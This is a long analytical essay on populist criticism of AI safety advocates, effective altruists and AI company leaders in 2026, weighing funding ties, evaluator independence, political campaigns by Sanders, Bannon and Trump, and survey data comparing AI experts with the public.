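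Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, also found that more than 80 influencers on X had likely taken money to share articles favourable to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most posts carried no disclosure, but one that did named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The posts appeared over more than a year, so they are not specific to September.

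### How the attacks match the five charges

**Distance from ordinary life.** The White House memo is the fullest version of this charge. It accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The first accusation repeats Hawley's 2019 complaint about citizens of the world, while the other two go beyond what Lasch or Hawley criticized. Some effective altruists do write about shrimp consciousness and the moral standing of future people. Forlini also cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of the movement's members leaned left.

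Anthropic's people answer that the effective altruist label does not apply to them. Amanda Askell, an early employee, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". This defends the company but not the advocates who accept the label. A better reply is that the supposedly remote elite is near the middle of public opinion on AI risk. In a Politico poll that Forlini reports, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Washington Examiner reported that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, though some Trump allies doubt that the group is a real grassroots movement.

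**Self-interest presented as virtue.** Critics have a serious argument here, based on the concentration of money that Weiss-Blatt describes. If a few donors pay for most of the research groups, campaigns and training programmes in a field, then the field's apparent agreement is partly a result of whom those donors chose to pay. This can happen without anyone lying, because people who doubt that AI is dangerous don't get hired to study its dangers.

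Bass (2026) took the argument further in a post on X that he described as an audit. By his own figures, Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, held Anthropic stock worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He claimed that the foundation funds most of the AI safety field. He argued that this creates a loop in which Anthropic's growth lets the foundation pay for more warnings about AI and more evaluators to deal with the dangers they describe, while all the recipients depend on Anthropic's success. His claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong, because METR takes no cash from AI companies.

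The loop has a second weakness, which Trump unintentionally pointed out when he asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. A foundation that wanted its Anthropic shares to rise would have little reason to fund campaigns for slower development. Sacks answers with the regulatory capture argument, that the rules would hurt rivals more. Coxon fits the loop even worse. He accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives and left two months before his stock options would have vested, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

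The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more careful case against Jacob Coxon. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon feared AI long before he joined the companies, and that an organized network with media experience helped make his departure famous. He also thinks that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". If Goertzel is right, the public got a misleading story about a programmer who suddenly became afraid, but Coxon's fear could still be justified.

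The critique fits Amodei's conduct better than Coxon's. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The same test of conduct applies to the accusers. According to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), Sacks has extensive AI investments and has steered policy to the industry's benefit. He also endorsed a midterm campaign of more than $100 million against candidates who favour tougher rules.

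The critics have the best evidence for their charge that safety advocates hold authority without accountability. Politico reported in 2023 that effective altruism had gained influence in Washington, including at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets much of its money from the federal government. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an AI and biosecurity researcher complained that sheer repetition was pushing lawmakers to focus on extinction risks, and that the policy world had skipped research on the question "Is there risk?" The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, which supports the critics' point about who controls the money.

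Some of the influence came through staff whose salaries the donors arranged. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes how an Open Philanthropy technology fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through a series of forums in 2023 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp call this a direct channel of influence. The placement certainly provided access, and voters had no say in it. But Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he would probably have been a candidate to lead on AI even without the fellow.

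On the right, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared safety evaluators to the specialists who advised social media companies on disinformation. It described both as "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use ties to government and industry to make themselves overseers. The pro-Trump influencer Eagleman (2026) made a similar point in a post about METR: "It is not Congress. It is not voters."

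*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the best argument against METR's independence. It starts from METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a company could not legally audit it. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It recently received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Anthropic could also end METR's access to its models at any time.

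That last point looks like the most important objection, though Gyges ranks it least. Evaluators who had never met anyone at Anthropic would still have no power over the company if it could send them away, and evaluators with many friends there could do useful work if a law protected their access. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have the authority of the state.

METR's conduct since then partly answers the critique. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic did so and whether the redactions affected the findings. One critical review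 does not prove that METR is independent, but a group that existed only to improve Anthropic's reputation could easily have avoided writing it.

Coxon makes the same charge as Eagleman, though they disagree about which unelected people to worry about. Coxon's complaint about the company's Slack is that a few employees of a private firm are making a decision that belongs to everyone.

The charge of moral condescension against AI safety advocates only loosely matches the older critique of elites. Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, and the Post placed METR on the progressive side of the culture war by mentioning genderless pronouns and open borders. But Lasch and al-Gharbi complained of professionals who look down on ordinary people for their habits and opinions, while Hegseth was complaining about a supplier that attached conditions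 to a sale. Coxon reproached his own colleagues, whose gamble he called hubristic, and asked nothing of the public.

**Entry closed by credentials.** Critics in the campaign rarely mention degrees, even though effective altruists are highly educated. They complain instead about a closed circle of friends. Eagleman pointed to Amodei's old housemate and the housemate's wife, and Bass wrote that people at these organizations "just shuffle between" them. This complaint is close to the marriage test that the Ehrenreichs borrowed from Sweezy, applied to a few hundred people in the San Francisco Bay Area. METR replied honestly by disclosing its social ties, but the disclosure also confirms that those ties exist.

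### China and the hoax claim

Two of the campaign's main arguments are that slowing down would hand China the lead in AI and that the danger does not exist. Neither appears in the books about the professional class.

*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes how Sacks built Trump's original AI policy around China, rather than catastrophe, as the overriding threat. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing such models before release. Trump weakened the plan, which allowed 90 days for a review, after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and that the delay could slow American companies while China raced ahead.

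Conservatives can argue for faster AI development without any hostility to effective altruists. American rules do not bind Chinese laboratories, so a slowdown at home might change who builds the most powerful systems without making them any safer. It could also delay cures and jobs by a few years, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody can point to the ones that came late. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation uses American history to argue that the country became rich by managing risks while it kept building, and that safety should proceed alongside growth. Doescher (2026) argues in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* that the greater danger is AI that is too weak.

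Safety advocates take the China argument seriously, and some of them act on it. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff keep building because they expect a less careful competitor to win if they stop, which is the same argument with a different rival. He proposes coordination, beginning with agreements among American companies, though he said he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for an international effort. The disagreement is therefore about whether countries can make and verify such agreements, and how far behind China is. Evidence can help answer both questions, but the salaries, diets and friendships of the people asking them are irrelevant.

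The hoax claim conflicts with the critique of professionals. Burnham thought the intellectuals who worked out the managers' ideology believed in it, and al-Gharbi thinks the same of his symbolic capitalists. Their argument is that people sincerely come to believe what suits their class, whereas a "psyop" requires people who know the story is false. Hubinger gave his estimate under his own name while employed by the company it embarrassed, and Coxon reported hearing more fear in private than in public. Both could be mistaken, but they don't seem to be pretending.

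Trump has not always talked this way. According to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, he spoke during the 2024 campaign about the "dangerous" capacity of faked videos to start a nuclear war, and concluded that the country had to be very careful and also lead China. Someone can consistently believe that AI is powerful enough to decide a contest between nations and that it will never escape control. But the first belief makes the second harder to treat as obvious, and calling the worry a hoax avoids having to argue for the second.

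Unlike the China argument, the hoax claim also makes belief in AI risk a sign of party loyalty. Basu reports that staff at AI companies fear this, because warnings that voters read as anti-Trump would turn safety into another partisan test. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the administration casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Trump's allies made Amodei the face of "doomerism" even though Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, so position alone does not explain their choice of target. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei's politics made him an easy foil. White House officials had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and one senior official said Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

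### The left's version

Left-wing critics criticized effective altruism before the Trump administration did, and for almost opposite reasons. The right accuses safety advocates of holding the AI industry back, while most critics on the left accuse them of serving its interests.

The broadest version of this critique is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of overlapping ideas about improving humanity through technology and spreading it through space. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and explain why companies treat artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task, as a goal that needs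 no defence. They also argue that those racing to build such a system and those warning about it belong to one movement, and that talk of "safety" helps this movement avoid responsibility for the harm its products already do. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to test.

The paper explains why so many people who fear AI work at the companies that make it, which the right-wing campaign leaves unclear. Its weakness is that it infers guilt from ancestry. An idea's descent from eugenics is a reason to look for the old prejudices in it, but does not prove they are there. The bundle also treats bitter opponents such as Coxon and Sacks as allies, though they are on opposite sides of the industry's most heated argument. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, has since announced plans for an institute to oppose these ideologies,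 and hopes to influence the young progressives who won seats in the November midterms.

AlgorithmWatch's paper is narrower and better argued. Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks are real. They object to longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future should dominate decisions, and they mainly criticize its arithmetic. If a trillion people might live in the future, research that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, more than nearly any hospital could. With numbers this large, even a wild guess about a tiny probability can outweigh every present injustice. And the probabilities come from expert opinion, because there are no past cases of civilizations building superintelligence from which to calculate them.

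They add that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate, and that failure might end in collapse. This chain is too complex to put into a formula, so it gets less attention. They also find the resulting priorities suspiciously convenient for the companies. If AI stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it doesn't, lost profits won't matter because everyone will be dead. A company can therefore fund research on extinction while neglecting harms for which it might be sued today.

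The argument about arithmetic works against strong longtermism, but many safety advocates don't rely on longtermism. Hubinger's estimate concerns the next decade, and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone now alive comes to some 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Müller and Spielkamp could correctly reply that the 10 percent is one man's judgement. But that objection applies to every forecast of an unprecedented event, including a forecast that nothing will happen, so it supports caution about the figure more than indifference to the danger.

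Their point about convenience has held up less well. In 2025 it was plausible that talk of extinction did the companies no harm. In September 2026 it sent chip stocks down, prompted bills in Congress and led the president to publicly oppose Anthropic by name. The point still holds for attention, since weeks of coverage of superintelligence leave less room for data centres' water use or the discrimination algorithms already cause.

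Futrelle, writing in The Nation, rejects both sides of the September quarrel. He considers the administration's story about globalists a conspiracy theory and mocks the idea that "far-left" Silicon Valley billionaires exist. But he also thinks effective altruism began as a way to improve charity and turned into something much stranger, with excesses "far worse" than the doomerism Trump complained of. Some Democrats with money in the industry agree with him about effective altruism, for their own reasons. One donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are crazy and their claims about AI safety are "bullshit".

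Critics on the left and right thus attack the same people but want different policies. Sacks attacks effective altruists to keep rules off the industry, while Müller and Spielkamp want more rules, written with the people AI already affects and aimed at harms they can identify. A voter who came to distrust safety advocates through AlgorithmWatch's criticism would have no reason to oppose a testing law, and might well want it to go further.

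## The critique of AI companies and their leaders

Critics of AI companies mostly object to the wealth and power of the men who run them, and only occasionally to their philosophy. Other writers now quote the definition of "AI populism" that Jasmine Sun published on jasmi.news in April 2026. By her definition, AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it onto an unwilling public in order to lay people off and surveil them. They don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are safer, because they object to the kind of society these products bring.

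David Wallace-Wells used the phrase in a May New York Times column, excerpted in New Savanna's *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026). He worried mainly about concentration, with five companies, run by five men whom many Americans know by first name, selling tools meant to take over much of the country's economic and intellectual life.

Two months before Sun, the foreign-policy scholar Lissner (2026) described the same mood in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*. Late in 2025 she gathered more than 300 Americans from 29 states to ask about the country's role in the world, and found that they wanted to talk about AI. They complained about electricity bills, the hum of data centres, their children's education and their jobs. She concentrated on Arizona, Michigan and Georgia, so the group does not represent the country. Lissner expects a populist backlash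 to grow out of these worries. The people she met had noticed the costs of AI and doubted that they would see the benefits, but she does not report that they believed in an elite project of any kind.

### The grievances

Sun's definition includes layoffs and surveillance, and critics usually add concentrated wealth and the public's lack of a vote. On layoffs, Sun uses the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's distinction between technologies that let people do new things and technologies that replace them. The telescope put few people out of work, but the power loom took away the livelihoods of hand-loom weavers, who fought it. AI executives repeatedly describe their own product as the kind that replaces people.

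The evidence for mass job loss is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. A Stanford study that Bernie Sanders likes to cite found a 16 percent relative decline in employment, which is large, but the finding concerns younger workers in exposed jobs such as programming and customer service. Sanders also says that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. That figure comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), for which the HELP Committee Minority Staff asked ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. It is a chatbot's guess about what is technically possible, and employers may automate much less. In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) separately argued that the staff had overlooked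 existing evidence on inequality.

Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, quotes Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, predicting that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because AI would constantly record and report them. On wealth, Wallace-Wells points out that the United States spent more last year on AI infrastructure than on single-family homes, during a housing shortage of perhaps 10 million units.

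Nobody voted for the power loom or the internet either, so the complaint that nobody voted for AI needs a more careful argument. The complaint is stronger when applied to AI because the companies themselves predict such a large change. In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders repeated a forecast by Demis Hassabis that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. An executive who believes that forecast can hardly treat developing AI as a private business decision.

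### Sanders and the executives' own words

Sanders built much of that speech from quotations. Elon Musk had said that "AI and robots will replace all jobs", and Bill Gates had said that humans won't be needed for most things. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Dario Amodei had called AI "a general labor substitute for humans". Sanders concluded that "their goal is to replace workers".

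The quotations support less than that. All four men were making forecasts, and someone who predicts mass unemployment does not necessarily want it. Sanders also quoted OpenAI's charter unfairly. He gave the company's mission as building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the charter uses those words to define artificial general intelligence, and the mission is to ensure that it benefits all of humanity. Still, these executives are spending huge sums to bring about what they forecast, so their predictions are closer to statements of intent than the same predictions from an economist would be.

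Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres until Congress adopts strong national safeguards. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders goes much further and calls for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock to a public fund. The fund would have voting shares and equal representation on each board, so the government could block decisions that hurt the public. The fund would start by making direct payments to citizens. He reasons that the models learned from books, songs and code by millions of people, so the public has a claim on the proceeds, much as Norwegians have on their oil. He does not address the problem that public ownership creates for safety, since a government that owns half of a company also loses money when it delays that company's next model.

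Sanders makes the same case to conservatives. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an article for Fox News, he compares the industry's promises with those made for the North American Free Trade Agreement in the 1990s. Union leaders have adopted his vocabulary, and Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that many joined him in April to denounce "AI oligarchs".

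### Bannon and the divided right

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, was calling Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg "oligarchs" in January 2025, as they prepared to attend Trump's inauguration, according to OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025). Joe Biden had just used the same word in his farewell address. Bannon was then arguing with technology billionaires about immigration. He has since attacked the administration's alliance with them as "crony capitalism" and warned of a "technocratic elite", as AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* reports. AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns* reports his prediction that AI could "crush the working class" and lose Republicans the elections of 2026 and 2028.

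On September 15, 2026, the day after Trump's "sick conspiracy" post, Sanders and Bannon spoke from the same stage at a Washington event organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). The two men agreed about the companies but disagreed about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home.

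Other conservatives have taken the same side. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) reports that Amy Kremer of Humans First used to lead part of the Tea Party, a movement that began in 2009 in opposition to federal spending and power. At a National Conservatism conference, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called the AI industry "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists", according to a journalist's account in *Excerpts on AI*. He was applying the right's usual description of professors and civil servants to some of the richest companies in the world.

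Some right-wing populists distrust the same executives and want fewer rules. In *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized*, published September 14, the blogger Sundance (2026) accused Barack Obama, Musk and Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He predicted that someone would launch a destructive AI virus before the midterms and that politicians would use it to expand the government. In *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, published the same day, Bolt (2026) warned that regulation could cement the dominance of the largest firms.

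Trump has turned the argument over AI into one about loyalty. Hampton (2026), in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors'*, quotes him warning "Treasonists" and "Traitors" and saying that only China was happy about the opposition to AI. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the views of his own party's voters. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, puts Republican opposition to data centres at 47 percent that week. Conservative critics have sometimes overstated his position in return. Kyrylenko's headline had him calling AI holdouts "the enemy", but his post applied the word to anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence". De La Garza (2026) reproduces the post in *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*.

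### Closer to oligarchs than to professionals

Of the five charges, authority without accountability fits the companies best. Doctors at least answer to other doctors, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot remove him.

The charge of being distant from ordinary life also fits AI leaders, though wealth causes that distance more than schooling does. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that executives at several leading laboratories were surprised to hear how little the public likes AI. Rahul Vohra, who runs an AI email service, said of the backlash, "We don't really see that." His company doesn't build frontier models, so his answer proves little about the companies that do. The laboratory executives' surprise is harder to excuse, because the polls are public.

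The companies also present self-interest as virtue, but mostly in the way that large firms always have. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's April policy paper, which suggested a public wealth fund, with the company's political activity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put millions into a committee that fights state AI rules, and the company backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for large-scale harm. A gap between a company's publicity and its lobbying doesn't require a theory to explain it, unlike the conduct of al-Gharbi's professionals, who believe in the equality they preach.

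The two remaining charges barely apply. When graduates in Tennessee booed the record executive Scott Borchetta in May 2026 for praising AI, he told them to "deal with it", according to The Present Age's *A Seat on the Rocket Ship*. This was rude, but it wasn't a judgement of their morals. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came nearer to condescension in Arizona, where he called the graduates' fear rational and then blamed social media for amplifying it. As for credentials, Altman and Zuckerberg both dropped out of university. The enormous cost of the chips, data and energy needed for a leading model keeps newcomers out of this business, as the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato explains in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026).

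This critique is much more like the old American case against railway owners than the case against professors. The People's Party, which gave us the word "populist", demanded in 1892 that the government own the railways, and Sanders is asking for it to own half of the AI companies. Burnham expected managers to displace owners, but Musk and Zuckerberg both own and manage their companies.

### Who the elite is, and what to do about it

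| Critic | The elite | Its offence | What government should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Owners of AI companies | Taking jobs and wealth without consent | Halt data centres, take half the stock, ban superintelligence |
| Bannon | Technology billionaires and the officials who favour them | Crony capitalism at workers' expense | Cut off China, then restrict the companies |
| Sundance and Bolt | Large companies and politicians who want rules | Using regulation to entrench themselves | Refuse the rules |
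| Trump and Sacks | Safety advocates and their donors | Raising a false alarm | Refuse the rules |

Someone who tells a pollster that an out-of-touch elite controls AI could belong in any row of this table. Critics of the owners tend to want more regulation, because a law can limit the power owners already have, while critics of the experts tend to want less, because experts get their power from the law. Sundance and Bolt are exceptions, since they dislike the owners but think regulation would serve the owners' interests.

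Even populists who want tougher rules may dislike the institutions that enforce them. Fortunato argues that populist leaders and large technology firms are both hostile to regulatory agencies and independent courts, the leaders because these bodies obstruct decisive action and the firms because they slow growth. This describes Trump better than Sanders. Bannon's followers could find a testing law hard to support because it gives power to federal officials and technical experts, whom they also distrust.

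### Safety-minded leaders

Nearly everyone in the table criticizes Amodei. Trump's allies treat him as the chief doomer, Sundance lists him among those seeking regulatory capture, and Sanders names him with Musk and Altman among the "moguls" who stand to own the future. Gethin and his colleagues distinguish a learned elite on the left from a wealthy elite on the right. Amodei belongs to both, which helps to explain why the right attacks his outlook and the left attacks his fortune.

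Amodei's critics disagree about whether he means what he says. Trump's allies say he exaggerates the danger, while Sanders takes the warnings seriously and asks why Amodei is building what he warns about. Sanders's criticism is stronger because it doesn't assume a hidden motive. According to jasmi.news, opponents see Amodei as two-faced, though less so than Altman, for worrying about workers while profiting from their replacement. Coxon made a similar complaint about Anthropic, but about survival rather than jobs.

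Sun asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, whether he expected AI to create a permanent underclass, and he replied, "This is basically a societal choice" (extract reprinted in New Savanna, 2026). Clark thinks the default path is dire but that conscientious builders and policymakers can still steer away from it. He may be right, but his company is already making much of that choice, and most workers have no comparable say.

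Besides the argument about less careful competitors, Amodei can say in his defence that keeping quiet about the danger would be worse than warning people while building. But critics use such warnings against the executives who give them. One of Sanders's viral videos consists largely of clips of executives talking, and The New Republic complains that Altman and Amodei have spent years swinging between predictions of extermination and predictions of unemployment. Sun thinks people in the industry could say true things more tactfully. Some of them now seem to say less in public. Her sources were grim about jobs in private but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic", and in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours she discussed her observation that most people she knows in AI think the median person is "screwed". If executives learn to keep such views private, campaigners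 for testing laws will lose some of their best evidence.

Sanders cites proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic for public wealth funds as support for his own. But the passages he quotes mention only a stake for the public, and neither offers half the company or the votes to overrule its management.

### Is "populism" a fair word?

On April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect the same day, The New Republic reported. Within days, two other people shot at Altman's door. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

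Sun treated such violence as the extreme form of AI populism and grouped it with protests against data centres. Karpf, in *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*, called that grouping ridiculous. He argued that residents who speak at planning meetings have almost nothing in common with a man who firebombs a house, except that both are a problem for the industry. He expects companies to use the label to discredit lawful opponents, which he thinks would be foolish because people who can object through ordinary politics have less reason to turn to anything else.

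The Present Age raises a different concern, that commentators labeled an argument instead of assessing it. Madison Fuentes, who had just finished a creative writing degree at the University of Central Florida, explained that her classmates booed their speaker because AI was taking away job opportunities. The graduates use the technology and know what it does. Calling this populism encourages people to study the graduates' mood instead of checking whether they are right about the jobs.

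Mudde's definition helps here because it depends on what speakers claim, not how angry they are. Miller, who called AI developers traitors to the nation and "apostates to our faith", plainly meets it, while Fuentes falls far short. Sanders is harder to place. His stock tax is ordinary politics by that test, but in his Fox News article he says the true goal of the 1990s trade deals was to shut American factories, and he suspects the AI companies of similar bad faith. Sun's own definition is looser than Mudde's because it does not require a pure people, but it still requires an elite with sinister aims. It fits some activists and politicians well, but nothing in Lissner's conversations suggests that it fits most of the worried public.

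### Is the backlash about AI?

The technology writer Merchant (2026), in *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism*, thinks Sun's term "AI populism" makes ordinary populism look new, because in his view most people see AI as an extension of an economy that was already unfair. He cites an NBC survey in which adults under 35 gave AI a net favourability of minus 44, while people earning over $200,000 were one of the few groups that liked it. Ward (2026), in *What you hate about AI is the capitalism*, makes a similar case, starting from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism.

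Bannon's history supports them, since he was criticizing oligarchs before he said much about AI. So does Sun's own observation that politicians attach AI to policies they already wanted, such as Sanders's tax on billionaires. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says many Americans doubt they will be among the winners, judging by the past 20 years of technology.

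Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) points to China, where people are much more optimistic about AI despite high youth unemployment. It argues that Chinese living standards have risen for decades, so people trust their rulers to share the gains. That may be part of the explanation, but Chinese respondents also have reason to be careful about criticizing a technology their government promotes.

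Sharing the profits would not stop teenagers from forming attachments to chatbots or make it easier to control a system smarter than its makers, and Sanders lists both dangers alongside jobs. Still, if Merchant is right about what drives most of the anger, a testing law would not address the main cause. Voters might support the law because it binds companies they resent, but they could stay just as angry after it passed because it would not lower their rent or bring back entry-level jobs.

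## How well the description fits AI staff and safety advocates

Much of the anger at AI may really be about the economy, but the critics also make claims about particular people that evidence can support or refute. The five charges fit company leaders, company staff and safety advocates to very different degrees.

### Pay, schooling and location

AI company staff earn far more than most of the professionals Lasch and Frank described. Their pay packages are often in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and occasionally in the millions, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. (Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving.) Anthropic staff who hold shares could gain much more from the stock-market listing the company is preparing, which could value it at $2 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lind's definition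 of the elite includes both schoolteachers and Anthropic researchers, so being in that elite indicates little about a person's income.

There are few good figures on the backgrounds of AI staff. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier research on AI practitioners. Compared with the public, practitioners were better educated, better paid, more urban and overwhelmingly male, but also more racially diverse. That research predates ChatGPT and the hiring that followed it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so there is little reason to think their staff have become less urban since.

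In 2024, 2,078 people responded to the effective altruism movement's survey of itself. Of these, 69 percent were men, 75 percent were white, and the median age was 31. Seventy percent leaned left and fewer than 5 percent leaned right. Among those who named a university, about 30 percent had attended one ranked in the top 25 and almost 80 percent one in the top 200. A quarter were vegan. The organizers don't know how well the survey represents the movement, and they suspect that less committed members were less likely to answer.

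The critics describe effective altruists' schooling and politics fairly accurately, but they are less accurate about where effective altruists live. About 6 percent of respondents lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and 7 percent in London, and most lived outside the movement's main hubs. The closed circle of Bay Area friends that Eagleman and Bass described may still exist among people who run AI safety organizations.

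Effective altruists are also not the same people as safety advocates. Many effective altruists work on global health or farm animals, and some of the loudest safety advocates, such as Amy Kremer of Humans First, come from a different part of American politics.

### What experts and the public believe

People can be out of touch with the public in their beliefs as well as their incomes. The Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47 percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 percent of the public. Seventy-six percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24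 percent of the public. Another 43 percent of the public expected harm, and the rest were unsure.

Both groups may be forecasting correctly, since a machine-learning researcher may well gain from AI while a cashier loses. But if that explains the numbers, the experts are poorly placed to judge how much risk everyone else should accept. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite older research on other technologies in which experts tended to be especially tolerant of risks from their own field.

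AI experts and the public differ little on regulation. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, found that 56 percent of the experts and about six in ten adults, including 55 percent of Republicans, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Both groups doubted that anyone would regulate it well.

| Little or no confidence in | Public | AI experts |
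|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Two online surveys that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran in April and May 2021 may explain why people who expect such different things from AI agree about regulating it. The researchers questioned 3,524 adults and 425 students finishing a graduate AI course in an online master's programme. Nearly all the students had worked in computing or another technical field. The researchers estimated how opinions on six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis and weapons, were related to the benefits people expected and to cultural values such as individualism and scepticism about technology. People who expected to benefit were more supportive of using AI, but that expectation did not drive their views on governing it. The students were more supportive of using AI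 than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it.

The 2021 results are old, and a statistical model of survey answers can't prove causation, but the results are consistent with Pew's. People can look forward to a technology and still want someone to inspect it.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups gave similar ratings to AI in medical diagnosis and its use by criminals, but differed widely on AI that decides legal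 cases or takes part in political decisions. Those last two scenarios concern power over other people, the subject of the populist critique. Each scenario got only about 25 expert ratings, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

None of these surveys measured the opinions of the people who build the leading models. Pew's experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private business. Among the experts, 53 percent of the men but only 30 percent of the women were more excited than concerned.

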